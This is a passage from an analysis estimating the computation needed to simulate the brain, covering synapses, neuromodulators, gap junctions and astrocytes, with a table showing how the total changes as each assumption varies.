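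If 10,000 synapses shared one value instead, updating it at the same rate would take at most 1% as much computation as the spikes.

The table's figure for neuromodulators, 1e14 FLOP/s, is higher than the lowest baseline, 1e13, because it uses generous assumptions about neuromodulators, while that baseline uses minimal ones about synapses. With ten levels per neuron and 1 FLOP per update, neuromodulators would take 1e12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest baseline.

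### How the total changes with each input

The baseline is a brain with 1e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second, at 10 FLOP per spike. This gives 1e15 FLOP/s, about Carlsmith's median guess for a model of this kind. Adding all the other rows except Bhalla's brings the total to 5.6e15 FLOP/s. The next table changes one input at a time to show which assumptions matter most.

| Input | Total if it is ten times larger | Total if it is ten times smaller |
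|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 2.4e16 | 3.8e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 1.5e16 | 4.7e15 |
| Neuromodulator levels per neuron | 6.5e15 | 5.5e15 |
| Gap junctions per neuron | 3.3e16 | 2.9e15 |
| Time steps per second for gap junctions and fields | 3.7e16 | 2.5e15 |
| Updates per second for whole astrocytes | 5.8e15 | 5.6e15 |
| Updates per second for astrocyte values at synapses | 1.5e16 | 4.7e15 |
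| Width of the cubes for electric fields | 5.4e15 | 1.6e17 |

Neuromodulators and whole astrocytes barely affect the total, even when their inputs are wrong by a factor of ten. Gap junctions affect it more, mostly because the starting assumption of ten per neuron is so high. Narrowing the cubes is the only single change that raises the total above 1e17 FLOP/s.

Several inputs could be wrong at once. With 1e15 synapses and ten updates per second, updating the astrocyte values at synapses alone would take 1e17 FLOP/s. Measuring how often those values change independently would therefore improve the estimate much more than counting astrocytes more accurately.

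*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* predicts that dendrites, neuromodulators and glia would add orders of magnitude to its estimate of 1e16 FLOP/s. To reach 1e18, a brain with 1e15 synapses would need about 1,000 extra FLOP/s per synapse. Ten interacting quantities at every synapse, each updated 100 times per second at 1 FLOP per update, would add that much. Chemistry in dendrites might plausibly involve that many quantities at each synapse, but it is hard to see how neuromodulators could, because thousands of cells share them.

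### What it would take to exceed 1e17

Simulating neuromodulators would have to take 1,000 times as much computation as in the table to reach the top of Carlsmith's range. A simulation could require that much if it divided each neuron into 1,000 compartments and stored all 100 levels separately in each. This would make sense only if the molecules that respond to neuromodulators behaved differently in each compartment, so the simulation would in effect be modeling the chemistry inside the cell.

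Gap junctions would also need molecular detail to reach 1e17 FLOP/s. Even with ten per neuron, each update would have to take 100 FLOP instead of 3. A simulation might need that many operations if it modeled how the channels within a junction open and close, but the current through a junction depends on its overall conductance, which changes over minutes.

Modeling astrocytes as whole cells would have to take 5,000 times as much computation. Dividing each one into 5,000 compartments would increase the computation that much, but at the lower synapse count this is about one compartment per synapse, so the model would no longer treat the astrocyte as a single unit.

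Modeling astrocytes with separate values at each synapse could take more than 1e17 FLOP/s, even without molecular detail, if they were somewhat faster or more complicated than the table assumes. In Kozachkov's memory model, ten couplings per astrocyte process would take 2e16 to 2e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With 270,000 synapses per astrocyte, coupling every process to all the others would take at least 5e20 FLOP/s. That is 25 times the limit based on Christiano's judgment about ATP, which is another reason to doubt that real astrocytes use the fully coupled version.

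Chemistry inside neurons would add 1e17 FLOP/s if each chemical computation took one FLOP, and 2e17 if each took two. But if a simulation could replace every thousand of Bhalla's computations with one simple rule that took 10 FLOP, the total would fall to 1e15 FLOP/s.
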